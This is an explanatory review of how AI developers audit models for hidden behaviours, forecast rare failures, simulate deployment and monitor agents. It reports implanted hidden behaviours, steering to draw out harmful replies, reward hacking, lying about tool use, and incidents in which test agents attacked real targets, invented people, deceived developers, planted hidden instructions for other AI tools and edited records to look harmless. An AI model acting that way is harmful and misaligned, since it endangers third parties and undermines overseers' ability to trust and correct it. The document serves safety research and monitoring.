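In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own, the same three techniques did no better than chat. It didn't use the plain-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce good evidence that the investigator doesn't use well. The Petri summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others, partly because the investigator followed the leads in them and asked fewer questions of its own.

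How the researchers implanted a behaviour mattered about as much as which tool the investigator used. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time on those trained on conversations with the stricter kind. On this hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The plain-text tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, probably because it prompts a model to produce the kind of text it was trained on. That text included 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, which wouldn't exist for a behaviour nobody expected, so the tool may be less effective at finding one.

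Even the hardest test may overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit. The investigator knew there was a hidden behaviour to find, and it was not penalised for nine wrong guesses out of ten. In a real audit, somebody would have to check all ten guesses, and the model might have no hidden behaviours or fifty. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

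Skapars and Manino's BLOOM-WILT shows how much a better search can change the outcome when the behaviour already has a name. It extends Bloom in two ways. The auditor reads its earlier scores and revises its strategy, and the program also steers the tested model's replies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. BLOOM-WILT computes these probabilities twice, once normally and once with an added instruction to misbehave, and combines them:

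score = log p(normal) + β × log p(told to misbehave)

The model behaves normally when β is zero, and when β is one the program in effect multiplies the two probabilities and rescales the results. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of starting a harmful sentence and a 99% chance of starting a harmless one, and the added instruction changes these to 90% and 10%. The products are 0.9% and 9.9%, so the steered model starts the harmful sentence about 8% of the time. A further rule excludes tokens that the unsteered model would almost never write. The steering therefore favours harmful replies that the model could plausibly have produced without it.

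Skapars and Manino tried this on four small models and eight behaviours. With the same computing time, BLOOM-WILT scored higher than ordinary Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations. When the behaviour was encouraging self-harm, the average score for Qwen3.5-4B rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum. Ordinary sampling needed between 11 and 898 attempts, with a median of 48.5, to match one steered reply. BLOOM-WILT also changed which models looked safe. On three of the behaviours, Qwen3.5-4B seemed more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B under ordinary Bloom, but the two were equally bad under BLOOM-WILT.

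These scores measure how easily someone can draw out a behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how often users would see it. In Qwen3.5-4B, political bias and self-harm encouragement had similar gaps between ordinary and steered scores, yet closing the gap through ordinary sampling took 63 attempts for one and 898 for the other. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which developers have for their own models but outside auditors often don't.

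Audit results can also change when the tested model stays the same. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied the background material they gave Petri's auditor while it tested coding agents for reward hacking. They ran about 20 audits per condition for each of four pairings of auditor and tested model. Giving the auditor a real software project to draw on lowered the reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, on a scale of 1 to 10. The other two pairings already scored near the bottom. Giving the auditor records of the tested model's performance on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

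Most of that increase came from a single paragraph, the benchmark's abstract, which the researchers had included with the records. The abstract alone had nearly the same effect, presumably because the auditor learned from it what kind of task can lead a model to cheat. The increase disappeared with a differently worded description of reward hacking. Neither kind of material consistently affected the scores for flattery or for complying with harmful requests.

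The lower scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic has given auditors real system prompts and tool definitions to make audits more realistic, and in the two pairings where the project lowered the score, the judges also rated the scenarios as more realistic. The earlier scores may have been too high because the models were reacting to contrived situations, or the project may have tied the auditor to one setting and made it less inventive in tempting the models to misbehave. Slater and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it does mean that a fall in a model's Petri score between two versions is evidence of improvement only if the auditor, its instructions and its background material stayed the same.

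### Searching without a list of suspects

Some methods look for differences in behaviour and leave people to decide which are bad. Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, compares agents' actions this way. It splits each transcript into single actions and has a language model summarise each one without task-specific details, so that two agents searching for a function in different projects get similar summaries. It then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together, and highlights areas where one group of transcripts has many more actions than the others. The groups might be different models on the same test, or one model on different tests. A person clicks on the highlighted clusters and reads a few examples.

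On Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite deleted code, one cluster stood out for the model MiniMax-M2.5. The agent had been recovering the original code from the project's history, through a flaw nobody had reported before. After the test's maintainers fixed it, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. The researchers also rediscovered known cheating on two other tests. A reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach the first real case within about four actions on average, while one choosing at random would need 6, 29 or 91, depending on the test.

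Hodoscope relies on misbehaviour being more common in one group than in another. If every model cheats equally on every test, its map has nothing to highlight. Most of the unusual clusters are harmless differences in style, so a person still has to recognise the cheating. Once that person has described a new kind of cheating, ordinary monitors can look for it. Giving weaker judges Hodoscope's examples in their instructions made them somewhat more accurate.

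Developers can also compare two versions of a model, since they usually have an older one that they know better. Kempf and colleagues found that a language model that describes differences between two models' answers does about as well as a method that examines the models' internal workings, and usually gives more general descriptions. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead runs both versions on the same ordinary text and compares the probabilities they give to every possible next token. A version with extra training on baking might give words such as "oven" a slightly higher probability even in text about something else, long before it produces anything odd. The tokens whose probabilities rise most hint at the subject of the extra training.

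The two models don't have to be related. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal features of models with different architectures. The method doesn't require researchers to specify which behaviours to look for. It found features linked to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two Chinese models, to American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and to refusing requests for copyrighted material in an OpenAI model. All such comparisons miss faults that both models share, because they reveal only differences.

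Limited-parameter fine-tuning can test a model for a behaviour that researchers suspect, even if they don't know what triggers it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allow only a random 3–25% of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour should come to show it more easily than one that must learn it from scratch. They divide the model's score after this restricted training by its score after unrestricted training, and compare the ratio with those for other models or other behaviours.

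The first test of restricted fine-tuning used models that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard techniques for getting a model to reveal itself failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved ones. Restricted fine-tuning succeeded, though the best percentage varied and one behaviour, leaving tasks half done, was hard for every model to learn. The method also separated seven of the AuditBench models from a normal model using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour, so a tester doesn't have to guess the behaviour exactly.

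Kane and colleagues' method also worked on behaviours that nobody had implanted. In their search, Chowdhury and colleagues had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it did not run, but they had found no prompts that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and repeating it for every behaviour someone might suspect would take a lot of resources.

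### Whether implanted behaviours are a fair stand-in

AuditBench can report a success rate only because the behaviours to be found were implanted and so known in advance. Its usefulness for judging real audits depends on whether implanted behaviours are about as hard to find as ones that arise on their own, and there is good reason to think that many are easier. Researchers usually implant a behaviour by briefly training the model on one subject, which can leave a concentrated trace inside it, whereas a behaviour that builds up over months of varied training may leave a more diffuse one.

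Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the way a habit is implanted in a model affects how easily it can be found. They gave small models three harmless habits: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They implanted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training until all versions showed it about equally often, so that differences in strength would not explain why some versions were easier to detect. Then they applied four methods that examine a model's internal activity.

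The methods' success varied greatly with the training, the habit and the model. In the most realistic version, the researchers mixed the habit into part of the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, which often made it harder to find. The habit was much harder still to find when they trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had it. The models had only about a billion parameters. The study also concerns tools that look inside a model, so it doesn't directly measure how well auditors would do if they could only talk to the model. But AuditBench found that those auditors' success also varied greatly with how the habit was implanted.

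Activation oracles, models that describe another model's internal activity in words, may have a further problem. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues found that these tools suit behaviours added in an identifiable fine-tuning step, for which an earlier version of the model without the behaviour exists. Behaviours that emerge in the first, longest stage of training, or gradually across the later stages, are harder to detect and are also the ones a developer is least likely to have expected.

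Testing auditors on natural behaviours, as Kane and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but such a test can only use behaviours that somebody has already found. Researchers know about Qwen's false claims because an automatic search found them, and about ChatGPT's goblins because people noticed them. A tool that detects every behaviour in the test could still miss kinds that nobody has found yet.

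## Estimating how often a rare behaviour will occur

Developers who test for a behaviour and don't find it still learn that it can't be very common. But a popular model answers far more requests in a day than anyone can test, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release. Developers therefore need to know how rare a behaviour must be to escape their tests, and how often it might occur in use.

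### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

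p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n trials would have had less than a 5% chance of not showing the behaviour. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, though it may be far lower or even zero.

After 300,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that allows up to ten failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 million trials without a failure, and one a year would take more than a billion.

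Models with similarly high accuracy scores can fail at very different rates. A model that is right 99.9% of the time makes 1,000 mistakes in a million uses, while one that is right 99.999% of the time makes ten. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that the estimated failure rates of models with accuracy above 99.9% differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. A developer who runs 3,000 prompts 100 times each has 300,000 trials, but if failure depends mainly on the prompt, the test gives little more information than 3,000 trials would, and the limit is closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100,000. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that engineers usually justify assuming independence because a program's memory resets between tasks. An agent's tasks, however,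 may be linked through its memory or tools, so one early mistake can cause many later ones.

The trials must also resemble real use, because small differences can greatly change how often a behaviour occurs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models they were testing. Rewording one request raised the small model Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Thousands of trials with the original wording, all without a harmful answer, would not have revealed this risk.

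### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures treats all clean trials alike, even though some inputs may have come much closer to producing a failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each input's elicitation probability, the chance that the input produces the behaviour, and extrapolates from the highest values to a much larger number of inputs. The method has five steps.

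1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test input, either by calculating the probability of a specific answer or by sampling many answers and counting.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −1.53 when p is 1%, and 0.37 when p is 50%.
3. Estimate the survival probability S of each high score, meaning the fraction of inputs that score higher. Among 1,000 inputs, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
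4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the number of inputs expected in use.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that for the scores this is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of S falls in a straight line.

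The last step needs a formula for Q(n), the score that one input in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, and log(1/n) is −log n, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in their final line, which appears to be a sign error, since the previous line leads to log n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign. The forecast score Q converts back into a probability by p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

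For example, suppose that among 1,000 test inputs the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, the tenth-highest is one in a million, and the points between them lie on the line. Each tenfold increase in inputs then multiplies −log p by two-thirds, from 9.21 for 1,000 inputs to 6.14 for 10,000 and 4.09 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 inputs is therefore a probability of 1.7%, or about once in 60 attempts, although no test input had a probability above one in 10,000. With the wrong sign, the forecast would be 99.6%. The published forecasts were accurate enough to suggest that the error is only in the printed formula.

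Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the results for much larger sets. They compared it with fitting a log-normal distribution to all the test inputs, which gives the highest values no special weight. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

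| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, is large, but some very bad forecasts raise the average. When the researchers used 900 inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

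The chance of at least one failure can be high even when every input looks safe. If each of 100,000 inputs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere, using 100,000 sets of instructions for different jobs and personalities as inputs. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal distribution. The errors were larger, at 14 and 18 points, on questions where no test input had made the bad choice the more likely one, which are the cases that need a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

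### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

Sampling thousands of answers to every test input takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which leaves out every other way of wording it. Angell and colleagues show how much testers can miss when they take only a few samples. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

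To avoid so much sampling, they use importance sampling. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version, and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's rate. If 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they needed access to the model's internals and relied on another model to judge which answers were harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate small probabilities and suggests using the results in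 the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among inputs they had held back. They randomly divided 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% to predict the worst case in the other 70%. The predictions were close, but this is easier than forecasting real use because the held-back set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and most of its requests probably had close paraphrases in the test set.

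*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs using only a model's answers. The researchers generate artificial prompts from random numbers and approach the rare behaviour in stages. If 10% of prompts produce an answer above some length, 10% of those produce one above a greater length, and 10% of those pass a third threshold, the chance of passing all three is 1 in 1,000. At each stage they generate new prompts that already pass the previous threshold, so they never have to wait for a 1-in-1,000 event. With as few as 200 trials, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers. These estimates apply only to the artificial prompts. The researchers say the estimates are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting how often users would see the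 behaviour.

### When the line points too low

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two conditions for a good forecast from the ten highest scores. The line must stay straight well beyond the last test input, and the test must include the kinds of input that turn out to be worst in use. Suppose one prompt in 100 million reliably makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. If the model's answers to ordinary prompts give no information about its answers to these, no method of extrapolation can correct for leaving them out of the test.

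The forecasts were tested on real conversations marked as toxic, by measuring the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen because the error was large, the highest probability was about 60 times the forecast.

Random variation usually has the opposite effect. Schwarzer and Niekum show that fitting ten points as Jones and colleagues do tends to make the forecast too high, even if the tail is perfectly straight. This may help explain why the original forecasts were more often too high than too low. The bias offers little protection against underestimates, because a developer looking at ten points on a line cannot tell whether a rare and much worse kind of input is missing.

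Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecasts become accurate. In two artificial settings designed to make the original forecasts fail, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic conversations, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2. Training against a safety measure carries the same danger as penalising a model's chain of thought, since the model may learn to score well without becoming safer. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in its training.

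### Replaying real conversations

For less rare behaviours, developers can avoid extrapolation by testing a new model on real conversations, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe its five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
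2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated auditor to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often it appears. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

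The fifth step makes deployment simulation unusually easy to check, because the forecast can be proved wrong. The samples are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, some involving forbidden content and others involving conduct such as lying about using a tool. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the conversations.

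OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

### How the forecasts compared with simpler ones

OpenAI's existing tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with deployment simulation on 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

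Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties. All three concerned extremist content, which none of the models produced on those prompts, so the prompts gave no direction of change. In the other ten cases, deployment simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. Failing to detect a change is a real weakness in a test, but the gap without the ties is much smaller than the overall 92% against 54%.

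The researchers also preregistered three hypotheses, filing their predictions and statistical tests before looking at the results for GPT-5.4. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the results.

The data did not support the main hypothesis that deployment simulation would predict rates better than assuming each rate stayed the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p ≈ 0.66). Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation had the smaller error in eight of those. Developers most need a forecast when rates change this much, but they can't know in advance which categories will change, and assuming no change is bound to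 do badly in categories selected because they changed.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
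| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, because the simulation detected a threefold rise that the previous model's rate could not have revealed. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This occurred 21 times as often as forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Fabricated facts counted against the simulation even more in the test of the main hypothesis, because the forecast was well under half the actual rate, while the previous model's rate was fairly close to it.

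The second hypothesis was that the simulation would estimate rates better than the difficult prompts. It did so in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the results, so they do not count this as confirmation.

The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations, and the audit found none. With roughly 700,000 conversations, the 3/n rule would give a limit of 0.0004%. The researchers used a stricter standard because an auditor can overlook a behaviour that appears only once. They assumed their auditor would recognise a new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours, which raises the limit to about 20/n. The assumption about the auditor matters more than the arithmetic, and there is little evidence for it. In a retrospective test,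 the auditor would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was only one behaviour, and it was fairly common.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people start using the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the model's real operating conditions. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Since these conversations already reflected how people used the new model, any remaining difference from the actual rates had to come from the simulation. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from its own users with its replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's users, keeping the simulated conditions the same.

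Most of the largest errors came from the simulated conditions. If the simulation had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT's users get, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the published error figures are for a version of the method that OpenAI no longer uses, and only forecasts for later models can show how much the correction helped.

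Rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed between models. This may be partly because OpenAI altered the model's instructions after release. Using only the most recent conversations might reduce the error.

Deployment simulation can still miss very rare behaviour. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Developers still need to extrapolate or deliberately search for such failures. Old conversations may also contain nothing that would trigger a failure involving a new tool.

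### Agents and public conversations

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the files and systems the agent used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model use the real files and systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 transcripts of employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. At first, a model that compared real and simulated transcripts mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. This shows that the transcripts looked real to one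 judge model. As a more direct check, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4's own work and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the actual ones.

OpenAI has since used the method to compare agents before release. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card for Astra. This comparison can be useful even if the simulated rates are somewhat wrong, as long as the errors affect both models similarly.

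Researchers outside the company can't replay its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. Although the conversations were two or three years old, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

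Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error for misaligned conduct from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditor, the two rankings were almost identical. This is surprising because Petri generates high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat consists largely of short, ordinary chats. They suggest that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations may indicate something about its behaviour when the stakes are high, or that common faults such as invented facts may largely determine Petri's overall scores. They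 don't know which explanation is right. If common faults do largely determine the scores, a good overall score on either test is weak evidence that a model avoids rare and serious misconduct.

WildChat was least useful for estimating agents' behaviour. In the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. OpenAI made its own simulations of agents realistic by using private code and records of earlier tool use, and outside auditors have no public equivalent of this data.

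## Monitoring systems while they work

Forecasts made before release are least reliable for agents, so developers also have to monitor agents while they work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual arrangement, in which one capable model reads another's actions and written reasoning while ordinary security software monitors the network.

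### The parts of a monitor

Designers of a monitor have to decide what it reads. Network traffic recorded by equipment outside the sandbox is hard for an agent to falsify, but it usually reveals little more than where data went and how much was sent. A log of actions shows which commands the agent ran and which messages it sent. The chain of thought may reveal why the agent took those actions, but it may not be accurate.

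A monitor also needs a scope, a description of what the agent may do. A security exercise may require the agent to break into a computer, which would be a crime almost anywhere else, so a monitor that sees only the command can't tell whether it is allowed. When outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to define the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries of each exercise, and to give the monitor this scope.

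The designers then set a threshold, the level of suspicion at which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless work.

Developers must also choose what happens after an alarm. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic built a monitor that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment. The monitor blocks such an action before it is carried out, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much like Bostrom's tripwire, except that a model judges whether the agent has met the condition. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is milder. It refuses a dangerous action and gives the agent the reason, but lets the agent keep working. After three refusals in a row, it asks the user whether to approve the action.

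### Stopping an action or reviewing it later

A monitor that checks each action before it runs can prevent harm. A review of finished transcripts comes too late for that, but the reviewer has more evidence, because the transcript shows what each action led to and how the run ended. Developers can also review the same transcripts again months later if they think of something new to look for.

False alarms do more damage when they stop the agent than when they come up in a later review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions in a run, and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. If every alarm ends the run, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.999^1000, or 37%. In a later review, the same mistake would take someone a few minutes to read. Designers can reduce the damage by having a blocking monitor look for only a few clear-cut things, or by letting the agent continue after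 a refusal, as auto mode does.

Blocking also takes more computing than reviewing afterwards, since the monitor has to judge every action while the agent waits, whereas reviewers can work in batches or read only a sample. Before the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. If a company reads one transcript in ten, even a perfect reviewer has a 90% chance of missing a single bad run. Anthropic now uses live monitors that halt test and training runs, and it reviews nearly all of its internal agents' work afterwards.

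### The UK institute's incident

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks. The agent started inside one network but had to break into the other. In both, it worked towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

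According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, some of them against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The agent mistakenly connected a real open-source software project with its task and tried to get malicious code accepted into it. It invented people to vouch for the code, sent the project's developers deceptive messages and malicious files, and left hidden instructions for other AI tools to find. When somebody objected in public, it edited its earlier contributions to make them look harmless. A timeline from the institute's technical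 report, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, covers 34.5 hours. Willison (2026) called the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

The project's maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment and nothing else. Agents in other runs found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

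The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the tests began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They then went through all 122 runs. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), an analysis by a researcher at an AI security company, reports that these runs contained more than 212,000 messages. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, with close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed.

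The response was fast only because the agent happened to leave the network by an unusual route, which general monitoring detected. Creating an account on a popular website or writing to a stranger might not have produced any unusual traffic. A monitor that checked the agent's actions against the permitted scope, which was only the simulated network, could have stopped the run when the agent invented its first false identity. The project's developers would then have received no deceptive messages. If the earlier agent that left its accounts online had also been stopped, later agents would have had nothing to reuse.

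Such a monitor would have needed a definition of what the agents were allowed to do, which the institute hadn't written. Its prompts did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and some prompts mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. According to Pignati's account of the technical report, monitoring a hacking exercise is also hard because assigned and unauthorised work both look like attacks. A monitor that simply looked for hacking would have raised alarms from the start, even when the agents were doing assigned work. But persuading a stranger to accept code is easy to distinguish from attacking a simulated machine, and a rule against contacting outsiders would have covered the worst run.

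AISI had judged it an acceptable risk to give earlier models open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It is now building monitors that can flag or block actions during a test. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said of this and the summer's other incidents, "You just don't test without monitoring," as quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

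The agent's edits to its own contributions also show how a later review could be misled. The law firm Lowenstein points out that investigators usually treat logs and project histories as by-products of the conduct under investigation, but an agent can create and alter such records itself. Reviewers therefore need a copy of the transcript that the agent cannot change.

### Trying monitors on past incidents

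Anthropic has tested how its monitors would have responded to three of its own incidents, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in exercises built by an outside company. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and used what it gained to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research model also attacked outside systems but stopped when it identified them as real.

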